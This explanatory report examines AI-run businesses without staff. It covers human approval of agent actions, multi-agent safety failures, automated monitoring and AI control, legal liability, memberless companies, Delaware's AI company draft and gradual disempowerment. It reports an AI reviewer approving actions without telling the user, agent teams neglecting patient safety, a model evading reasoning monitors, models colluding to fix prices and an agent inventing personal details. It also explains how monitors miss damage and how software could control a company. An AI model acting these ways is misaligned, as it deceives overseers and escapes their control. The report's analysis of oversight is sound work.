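People can also be wrong about how much they are approving. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With Claude set to "Needs approval", an AI reviewer sometimes approved actions without telling the user, including creating an email draft. A draft is harmless, but an owner who believes they approve every action may not check for actions the AI reviewer approved instead.

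### When every agent minds its own part

A problem can also be missing from the reports because no agent looked for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Catching that many cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, which brings the average to $1,445 even if the other 73 cost only $500 each.

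The teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the comparison, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. An owner therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on another kind of work.

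Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which members of a group leave to each other a problem that they would have dealt with alone. Agents working in a team were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients, or try to fix it. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker in the news task. The 84% may be too high because the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how well each program had done. Although it had to quote evidence for every label, it may have looked harder for neglect in the bad runs.

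People often want an agent to stay within its assigned job, but this becomes dangerous when nobody has the job of looking at the whole. The same thing happened on a small scale in Steve-001, where two agents kept passing a website update back and forth.

Having agents review each other's work was not a reliable remedy, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Nor was telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and a group chat helped only in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of single agents, but in the news task it closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.6.

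A similar combination worked for teams writing consulting proposals, but all the experiments used Anthropic's models. An agent that can change any part of the system can also do more damage if it goes wrong, and owners would have to accept this new risk. The owner of a translation business could limit the risk by letting a safety lead stop any delivery but not spend money.

### The dispute over humans in the loop

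"Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage," Andon Labs writes in its Y Combinator profile. The company wants to build what it calls the Safe Autonomous Organization, using research on *AI control*, which covers techniques meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is trying to cause it. Examples include restricting the model's access and having other models monitor it.

The profile doesn't give reasons, but the evidence above suggests some. People approve nearly everything, and they can't keep up with agents that make thousands of decisions a day. Having someone who appears to be in charge may also make everyone else less careful. If human approval catches one dangerous command in seven, a company that relies on it may be less safe than one that knows it has no such protection and so restricts its agents.

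Mitchell and her co-authors accept most of these facts but draw a different conclusion. They think people fail because companies give them a job that nobody could do well, so companies should redesign the job. Anthropic's data offer some support. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of whole plans. People seem to engage more with a plan, which is about what they want, than with a single technical command. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach. To find out whether people catch dangers in plans, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in them, as Anthropic did with single commands.

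Andon Labs' own shop also counts against the slogan. The people who prompted Luna to find its forgotten lateness policy had seen a pattern over several months that the agent had failed to act on, and they saw it without approving each action.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Andon Labs is probably right about people who approve routine actions one by one. But it has not shown that people are useless at noticing slow changes or deciding what an automated monitor should block, and someone has to decide what to block before any monitor can work.

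### Practice and planted errors

Bainbridge suggested that operators should run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. Studies she cites found that simple pictures can teach people to recognise some faults, but that learning to recognise faults does not prepare them for unfamiliar ones. Training for unfamiliar faults has to teach general ways of solving problems. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI, but they don't test the remedies they propose.

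The most useful exercise for the owner of a translation business might be to stop the agents for an afternoon and use the bank account and sent emails to work out what the business owes and has promised. An owner who can translate could also keep up that skill by translating a leaflet by hand now and then. Many owners of AI-run businesses will never have done the work themselves, so they would need to hire a translator to check the quality of the translations.

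Planted errors can both test supervisors and give them practice. If one decision in 1,000 is faulty, someone who reviews 100 decisions a day will see a fault about once every ten days. Planting two faults a day would make them about 20 times as frequent. Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. That objection is weaker if the reviewers know that some faults are planted and the real system keeps working normally. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors are a good way to measure attention, but not that they improve it.

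### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. This prevents *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. Mitchell and her co-authors cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, so owners may switch the feature off.

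Checking a system's decisions by making each one again from scratch is slow. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. If deciding a refund from scratch takes ten minutes, deciding 100 a day would take almost 17 hours. Deciding five chosen at random would take 50 minutes, and the owner could use any disagreements with the system to find out which kinds of refund need a clearer rule.

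### Automated monitoring

Automated monitoring has the best evidence of the three remedies, at least for single dangerous actions. Auto mode's 89% rate in Anthropic's experiment did not fall as sessions got longer. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial examples. Auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

A monitor can still miss damage that isn't visible in the command itself. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool. Auto mode allowed it, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. In another case, a database update deleted three tables. A different approver blocked both after receiving a short report of what the command had changed in a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for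 the full record, and approvals took no longer than they did without the report. Reports like this might also help human reviewers, since "deletes three tables" is easier to judge than an unfamiliar command.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading them in some tests. It therefore makes sense to monitor what agents change as well as what they write.

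Software can also monitor the human supervisors. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) used the same code reviews as Yu and colleagues to train a small program to detect habituation from the style of reviewers' comments. The program scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. That may be good enough to suggest a break or a change of task, but a reviewer whose comments have changed is not necessarily missing faults. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such data for surveillance. If a company tracks how long reviewers spend on each approval, reviewers can simply wait before clicking.

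Bainbridge's argument applies to the automated check too. Suppose agents issue 100,000 commands and 100 are dangerous. If the check blocks 89 of those, the other 11 are among almost 100,000 commands, so the dangerous share falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. A person reviewing everything that got through would have even less reason to pay attention. They would do more good by reading a sample of what the check blocked, planting new kinds of dangerous command to see whether it catches them, and changing its rules when it doesn't.

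## Who is responsible for an organisation without staff, and who can stop it

Somebody harmed by an AI-run business needs someone to sue, and it can't be the model. A company can act in law because a statute lets people create one by registering it. It then has a name, an address for lawsuits and its own property, which a court can order it to hand over. It can't write an advertisement or sign a contract itself, so courts treat what its authorised representatives do as its own acts. A model has no such legal status. A claimant would also find it hard to say what they were suing, since the same model may be running thousands of unrelated businesses at once.

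In American law, the word "agent" normally means a person, so an AI agent is legally closer to a tool, and its actions count as those of whoever uses it. This works well enough for contracts, because US statutes on electronic commerce let a program make one without anyone reviewing it. Fraud is harder, because someone usually has to have known that a statement was false. In a 2020 case about a trading program that made a very profitable deal on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, Singapore's highest court held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model because nobody plans its sentences in advance.

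### One false claim

Suppose an AI agent runs a business that sells energy-code reports, and it advertises a claim it made up, that every permit office in the state accepts them. A builder pays $79 for a report, one office rejects it, and the delay costs the builder $4,000.

The builder's best claim is against the company, which broke a promise about its product. It doesn't matter that no person wrote the promise, since Air Canada was held liable for what its chatbot told a customer. But if the company has only $900 in the bank, the builder can't recover more than that from it and will look for someone else to pay.

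| Who else | When they might have to pay | What usually protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | They knew about the claim, emptied the company's account, or never set up a company | Limited liability, which means an owner normally loses only what they put in |
| Directors | They took part in making the claim | They owe their duty of supervision to the company, not to its customers |
| Advertising platform | It helped to create the claim or, in the EU, kept showing it after learning it was illegal | US and EU rules that shield platforms from liability for other people's content |
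| Model developer | A defect in the model caused an injury or damaged property | It has no contract with the builder, and courts rarely make strangers pay for purely financial losses |

The payment company may be more useful than any of them, because the builder can dispute the card charge and get the $79 back without a lawsuit, though this would not cover the $4,000.

The developer would be more exposed to liability if the false claim had hurt someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damage to private property and lost data, but not losses from a builder's delay.

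### A company with no members

All this assumes that the company has an owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that it doesn't need one. His argument concerns the *limited liability company* (LLC), a flexible American form whose owners, the members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. It goes like this:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
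2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to doing whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The person withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.
4. The LLC continues to exist, and the agreement still binds it.

The second step relies on Bayern's central point in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), that an agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of a process. Just as a lease can tie rent to an inflation index, an operating agreement can tie a company's purchases to a program's output. Because the software decides what a legal person does, it can use much the same rights without becoming one itself.

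The jump from the third step to the fourth is the weak point. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model text for state laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that this rule isn't mandatory, though he thinks the law probably prohibits entities without human managers anyway. The lawyer Matthew Scherer concluded from the statutes and cases that a permanently memberless LLC would not work. Bayern has another method, which avoids the 90-day rule. A person sets up two LLCs with the same kind of agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both, so neither is ever memberless. Scherer accepted that software could effectively control a company through a loophole of this kind.

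Another objection is that judges would find some way to stop it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers critics who expect courts to refuse because the result is too strange, because judges fear robots, or because law exists for human beings. In a shorter piece for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) asks how a memberless LLC differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so never act. One difference is that any of those thousands could still go to court to complain that the company was wasting their money, while a memberless company has nobody with that interest.

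A ban in one state wouldn't be enough to stop such companies. American courts generally judge how a company runs itself by the law of the state where its founders registered it. Bayern concludes that one permissive state would let such companies operate in many others.

### An owner who dies

An organisation could also lose its owner by accident. Suppose a woman owns an AI-run translation business through an LLC and dies without telling anyone about it. The business earns $400 a month after paying for its models and hosting. Legally, her heirs inherit the right to the profits and can probably take over, but they don't know the business exists, so the AI agents keep running it. After a year the account has grown by $4,800, and no person has read any complaints the business received.

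The company may have legally dissolved after 90 days, but its server can keep running. The bank, the web host and the model developer could each stop the business within minutes, but none of them has much reason to look closely at a customer who pays on time. The business will more likely end when a card expires or the bank asks for new proof of identity. An agent willing to invent personal details, as Gemini 4 Neon was, might get past even the identity check.

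Fagan uses a similar example, an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions after the record of its owner is lost. He would use old property rules to decide who owns such a business. If the software runs on a server that one person or firm uses exclusively, the business belongs to them. If it runs on a large cloud service and nobody can trace the owner, the business goes to whoever first gains access and takes charge of it. If the business isn't worth taking, the state or a charity could pay a bounty to whoever takes it.

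Nobody now has a reason to look for ownerless businesses, and this would provide one. But rewarding the first person to get in would also give hackers an excuse to break into businesses that do have owners, since an owner who is in hospital for two months can look untraceable. Finders would take the translation business with $4,800 in the bank, but not if it also owed $50,000 to patients who had followed a mistranslated leaflet. To attract a finder in that case, the bounty would have to exceed the debts, or the law would have to free the finder from them, which would leave the patients unpaid.

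### Why punishment might not deter it

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thinks companies without human controllers are possible and would be dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) argues that they would do best in crime and other antisocial business, because having no humans to catch gives them the greatest advantage there. Registering a company would also give the software an identity it could use to trade and build up wealth without anyone realising it was software. LoPucki adds that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and that a company can move to another jurisdiction if one government objects.

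Suppose a fraud would bring in $100,000, the authorities catch one fraud in five, and the fine is $1 million. A person rich enough to pay faces an expected fine of $200,000, so the fraud isn't worth it. A company that sends its takings elsewhere and keeps only $20,000 has an expected loss of $4,000, and raising the fine to $10 million wouldn't increase it. Human fraudsters use empty companies for the same reason, but they can go to prison, while a company with no people in it has nobody to imprison.

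The argument is convincing about fines but less convincing about how such a company would come to commit crimes. A person who sets one up to defraud people can still go to prison if the police can trace them. Whether the software would commit fraud without being instructed to depends largely on the model, and some models refuse even to enter a false birth date. The company also needs a bank, a hosting provider and an AI supplier, any of which can cut it off without proving a crime. That protection is weaker against an organisation that runs its own copy of an open model on rented computers and holds its money in cryptocurrency.

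### The DAO

The DAO, a venture fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, is the best-known organisation that its own members couldn't stop. By the end of May 2016, thousands of investors had put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency.

The flaw was in the function that let members leave with their share. The program sent the ether before reducing the member's recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker used a contract that requested another payment as soon as it received one. The program still had the old balance on record, so it paid again. With a balance of 100 ether, 30 rounds would yield 3,000. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, worth more than $50 million.

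Anyone could watch the attack, but nobody could pause or edit the program. Members could move the fund's money only by voting on a proposal, which took two weeks, while the attack took hours. Programmers had publicly warned of the type of flaw it exploited some days earlier, but a repair would also have needed a vote.

Under The DAO's rules, the stolen ether had to stay in a copy of the fund for several weeks before the attacker could spend it, which left time to recover it. Meanwhile, volunteers exploited the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Ethereum's developers then wrote a new version of the network's software that transferred the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the people running the network adopted the new version on 20 July. A minority refused on principle and kept the original ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft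 was never reversed.

Only the people who ran the infrastructure beneath The DAO could stop it, and they had to rewrite a shared ledger to do so. Owners can't count on such a rewrite. In November 2017 a user accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether in digital wallets made by the company Parity, and the Ethereum community declined to reverse the freeze. An ordinary online business is much easier to stop, because its bank and its web host can act without a vote.

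### When members have to pay

Two later lawsuits concerned who pays when a DAO breaks the law. The Ooki DAO ran software for trading with borrowed money. Its founders had handed control to the token holders and told them that this would help protect the business from regulators. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, sued the DAO for offering illegal trading. The regulator delivered the legal papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

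A federal judge in California agreed that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose who haven't registered a company. Nobody defended the case, so in June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. It did not order any individual token holder to pay. In a settlement with the founders, the regulator had argued that everyone who votes with their tokens is personally liable, but the default judgment didn't rule on that.

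The Lido DAO case went further. Lido runs a service that earns interest-like rewards on customers' ether. A man who had lost money on its tokens sued the DAO and four of its investors. In November 2024 another federal judge in California ruled that, if the facts he alleged were true, Lido was a *general partnership*, the form that the law assumes when people run a business for profit together without choosing another. Each partner is liable for all the partnership's debts. The judge let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly go ahead because the plaintiff alleged that they had taken a real part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because the plaintiff had not alleged enough about its role. This preliminary ruling decided only whether the case could continue, not whether anyone had to pay.

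The same rule could apply to two friends who let agents run a shop and never register a company. If the shop owed $4,000, the builder could collect all of it from either friend. Under the Lido ruling, an investor who reads the reports and votes on them is also more likely to count as a partner than one who does neither, which discourages oversight by the people best placed to notice trouble.

Several states have responded by letting DAOs register as companies, which limits their members' liability. Vermont passed a law for blockchain-based companies in 2018, and Wyoming passed one for DAOs in 2021. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern describes these laws as almost a safe harbour for his technique. But as first passed, Wyoming's law required that people be able to update the code of a DAO managed by an algorithm, and it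 dissolved any DAO that did nothing for a year. The update requirement would have ruled out The DAO, but the inactivity rule would not dissolve the dead woman's translation business, because it operates every day.

### Whether directors will have less to oversee

Companies with a board have people whose job is to supervise. Fagan argues that this job will shrink as machines improve. His reasoning is roughly this:

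1. Directors have to monitor the company, but they may rely on subordinates whom they have good reason to trust.
2. Once a machine does a task better than any human checker, a human check adds nothing.
3. Directors can then meet their duty by making sure that the machine is still better than people, for instance by keeping its software up to date.
4. Machines will eventually be better at monitoring too, so even this will become redundant.

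He imagines a company whose software prepares tax returns and reads the tax code for changes. At first the board might have human specialists check the updates. Later that would be as unnecessary as having an accountant redo a pocket calculator's sums by hand.

Present law partly supports the first premise. In *Allis-Chalmers*, a Delaware case from the early 1960s, employees of a large manufacturer fixed prices, and the directors were not held liable because they had no reason to suspect it. But in *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. In 2019, the state's supreme court applied this rule to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. It let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed because the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food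 safety, even though managers dealt with inspectors regularly.

A board that only checked whether its agents had the latest update would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's board. It would also have more reason for suspicion than the directors of Allis-Chalmers had, since leading models have colluded to fix prices in Andon Labs' published tests. The calculator comparison fails for the same reason, because a calculator doesn't leave its mistakes out of a report or gain anything by misleading a supplier.

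The law would also have to change before an organisation could do without a human board. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons (human beings), and Fagan notes that the same limit exists across the United States. Better machines could still reduce directors' work. Courts ask whether directors made a reasonable effort in good faith, and using a well-tested AI monitor might one day count as such an effort.

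For most small online organisations, though, directors' duties already matter very little. The duties protect the company and its investors, so if a sole owner fails to supervise, nobody else can sue for a breach of them. Delaware also lets an LLC remove most of these duties with a clause in its operating agreement.

### Delaware's draft law

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a form of company designed for AI managers. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, for a 30-month trial. Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

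An AIC would have exactly one member and an AI agent as its manager. The agent would have to record every action it took. During the trial, an AIC could deal only with other organisations, and a state official could suspend it or order its dissolution if it seemed to be breaking the law or harming the public.

The draft addresses the problem of proving what an AI knew by presuming that the company knows whatever its agent can work out from its training and abilities, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of what it did. A business cheated by a false claim would no longer need to find a person who knew the claim was false.

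It also blocks most of Bayern's methods, because a person stops being a member when they die, an AIC without a member dissolves, and no AIC can be a member of another. But only Delaware companies and similar bodies could apply for the trial, so an AIC's member would never be a human. If the person behind the parent company died, the company would still exist, and ordinary company law would decide what happened next.

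Most of the dispute is about money. Under Delaware's plan, the member would not be liable for what an adequately funded artificial intelligence company (AIC) did, except in cases such as fraud or business outside the AIC's stated purpose. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, head of the legal AI company Norm AI, argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal form gives victims a defined entity from which to seek damages. Frank Burns, a state legislator, expects the liability protection to "encourage riskier models to be used", according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). A congressional committee has demanded the state's documents on the plan for a similar reason. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* quotes the law professor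 David Hoffman, who called the plan "a solution in search of a problem".

Hoffman has a point, since an ordinary LLC already gives plaintiffs an entity to sue and shields its owners from its debts. But the draft may protect owners less than either side suggests. The member must keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, and creditors can enforce this. Suppose an AIC has $20,000, loses a lawsuit for $50,000, and the minimum is $10,000. Read literally, the draft requires the member to add at least another $40,000. That is hard to reconcile with the clause exempting members from liability for the company's debts, and a court would have to decide which provision prevails.

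The draft would protect people less well against slow harms. Once an AIC has dissolved and published a notice, people have three years to sue. If it had sold insulation designs that make walls rot after five years, the deadline could pass before anyone saw the damage. The draft lets the company ask a court to set money aside for such claims but doesn't require it to.

### Laws on AI personhood and human oversight

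Other states have instead passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms and machines from the definition of "person" in its statutes, as FastDemocracy records. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a similar bill, but the legislature ended its session with almost no new AI law, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports.

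Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, wanted to make sure that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). These laws stop companies from claiming that the AI itself is legally responsible. They don't affect Bayern's technique, because the legal person there is the company, and Tennessee's definition still includes companies. Owners can also still limit their liability through an ordinary LLC with $900 in the bank.

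A Missouri bill described in KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) would have gone further, barring AI from serving as a company's manager or director and making the owner or user responsible for any harm the AI caused. Ohio has considered a similar ban on AI managers. A company could easily evade such a ban by naming a person as manager and letting the agent make every decision. The rule on harm matters more, because it would put an owner's own money at risk.

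The EU regulates human oversight directly, but only for some uses. Article 14 of its AI Act requires the makers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the output, be aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override it, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. None of this applies yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed it, and the current text of *Article 14* gives two starting dates:

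| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses | Hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of products that already need safety approval | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* says that systems in the first group are exempt if they are on the market before the date the rules start to apply to them, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A business whose agents keep rewriting their own harness might lose this exemption quickly.

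A shop that sells funeral programmes would not be high-risk, and neither would most of the online businesses that agents have run so far. An AI-run recruitment agency that ranked applicants would be high-risk, so although it could still operate without staff, it would need at least one person, perhaps the owner, with the skill and authority to oversee the system and stop it.

### A named person, insurance or a way to stop

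Three kinds of rule could cover organisations that these laws miss. The table compares how each would deal with problems described so far.

| Problem | Named responsible person | Compulsory insurance | Tested shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim costs a builder $4,000 | Gives the builder someone to contact | Pays | Comes too late for this builder |
| Walls rot after the business has closed | May have no money | Pays, if the cover lasts long enough | Doesn't help |
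| The owner dies and nobody notices | Works if it is someone else | Pays for harm but lets it continue | Works if it happens automatically |
| Agents send strangers false invoices | Can order a stop | May refuse to cover fraud | Ends it quickly |

The cheapest way to make someone responsible for an organisation without staff is to require a named person. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper against AI personhood, recommends keeping AI under the control of natural persons, together with registration and decisions that people can read. The name could become a formality, because one person could sign for hundreds of businesses without understanding any of them. Limiting the number of businesses per person would help, as would making that person pay part of any damages. But it would be unfair to punish someone for a decision they had no practical way of preventing, so the law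 would also have to give them the passwords they need to intervene.

Insurance helps victims most. The insulation business could sell about 50 bad designs before the first wall rotted. At $50,000 per design, the damage would total $2.5 million, and a business with $100,000 could pay only 4% of it. An insurer would need to charge $500 a design just to cover the claims, but only $100 if the business paid the engineer $150 to check each one. Being careful would then save the business money, which it doesn't at present. The policy would have to cover claims made years after the business closed, and many liability policies don't.

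The difficulty with compulsory insurance is finding an insurer. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?* reports that by the middle of 2026 American insurers had 2,369 filings in force, across 49 states, that excluded risks from generative AI. Insurers have reason to be cautious, because one faulty model update could cause claims from thousands of businesses on the same day. If nobody will sell the cover, requiring it amounts to banning the businesses that need it. A ban may be right for businesses that design insulation but would be excessive for those that produce funeral programmes, so it makes sense to require insurance only where the possible damage is much larger than the business could pay.

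Almost all of these businesses would benefit from a way to shut them down, and it costs little. Applicants for Delaware's trial would have to swear that they can terminate their agent, but swearing to it doesn't show that they can. In a real test, somebody other than the agent would cut off its access to the bank, the email account and the servers without using the harness, which the agent may be able to change. An hour later they would check whether any money had moved or any message had gone out. They would also need a plan for customers who had already paid, because stopping a business can harm people too.

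A manual shutdown is no use when the only person who knows about it has died. The business could instead stop taking new orders unless a person confirms every 30 days that they are still in charge. This would have ended the translation business within a month of its owner's death, with at most a few hundred extra dollars in the account. It would also have interrupted the business of an owner who spent five weeks in hospital, but she could have restarted it when she came home.

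## Who holds power if organisations no longer need people

One shop without staff makes no difference to who runs a country. But if most organisations worked that way, companies and governments would no longer need most people's labour, and people might lose the influence that comes from being needed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own future, even if no AI system or dictator ever seized control. Their argument goes roughly like this:

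1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI can increasingly replace what people contribute, so this dependence shrinks.
3. Companies and states that hand more over to AI outcompete those that hold back.
4. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to serve them, and votes and consumer choices carry less weight.
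5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep elsewhere, for example because companies can spend their profits on lobbying.
6. So people's influence could shrink until they can no longer win it back.

There is some evidence for the first premise. Workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and his co-authors point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil money and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

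An organisation without staff is a small-scale example of the second premise, because it has no workers who could strike and no bookkeeper who could refuse to send a false invoice. An agent can refuse, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when completing a form would have meant inventing a birth date. But the company that trained the model has then largely decided what agents at thousands of businesses will refuse to do, whereas human bookkeepers would each have decided for themselves.

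Competition can reduce people's influence even if no business that employs them closes. If organisations without staff start with 10% of the economy and grow by 15% a year while the rest grows by 5%, they will make up about 63% of it after 30 years, even though the rest will have more than quadrupled. Kulveit and his co-authors call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than ever but decide much less. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence.

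### Ownership and votes

People don't need a job to own shares or to vote. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that if AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI advisers could invest the money for them, and governments could tax anything AI systems did earn. Davidson expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

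In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that property and taxes work only if a state enforces them, so people would depend on the state even more. Another commenter added that people who lose their savings can still earn a wage, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Kulveit also argued that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. A critic answered that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since one was executed and another deposed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it doesn't show that people would fail to notice the loss.

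Davidson's objection to the claim that everyone would lose power is convincing. But people who own no shares could still lose it, and he agrees that this could happen to most people.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which supports a form of AI-run corporation with a human owner, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But an election changes something only if officials, police and courts act on the result. People do those jobs today, and they can refuse to serve a leader who ignores an election. If AI systems did the jobs instead, whether the result was carried out would depend on who could give those systems orders.

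### Whether governments and citizens would respond

Governments have rebuilt their tax systems before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists three responses, sometimes late, to major economic changes: the welfare state in the late 19th century, modern income taxes in the early 20th and value added taxes later. Davidson adds that gradual disempowerment would give people time to understand it and react.

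Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. In the argument, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but people have organised and fought over new technology in the past. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives.

Kulveit answers a similar objection in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). When he says that people may lose economic power, others reply that the state will redistribute income, and when he says that the state may stop caring, they reply that democratic culture will prevent it. He thinks each reply is reasonable by itself but relies on another institution that is also coming to need people less. Redistribution could make matters worse, because a government that pays most people's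 income has power over them.

Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but they might not succeed. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because governments made those earlier reforms while they still needed many workers and soldiers, which is a reason to act early. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, reaches the same conclusion from the example of oil states. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. Their citizens do have little political power, so these two countries support the paper's argument about power but not about poverty. Norway also has large oil revenues but has remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

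*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people well now. If they don't, remedies that depend on them are less likely to work. The paper also describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate more to AI because they are slow, become less able as they delegate, and find it steadily harder to resist.

### Whether AI would help people organise

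Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and his co-authors list a similar remedy. Such an AI could help a great deal, since most people have no time to read a 900-page bill or find the other people it would hurt. Kulveit questions whom the AI would serve, because a large company or a government will probably have built it, and the AI's aims will reflect its builder's.

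*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one way such an adviser could gain power. In each round, a person does what the adviser says with probability *ε*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. *ε* rises when the person uses the adviser and falls when they don't. If each round of use closes a fifth of the gap between *ε* and 1, someone who starts at 10% will follow the advice 54% of the time after three rounds of use. An adviser can therefore use the influence it has to gain more. The model leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Making their own plans would be easier if the adviser explained its reasons.

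### When everyone has their own agent

Even loyal agents may serve a group of people badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents for each person with a single agent that acted for everyone. In its four settings, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for a software release, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups shared a food order or travel booking. An agent could easily handle any one request, but the shared resource could not cover them all.

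The table shows Claude Opus 5's results in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The separate agents could message each other.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | What helped the separate agents |
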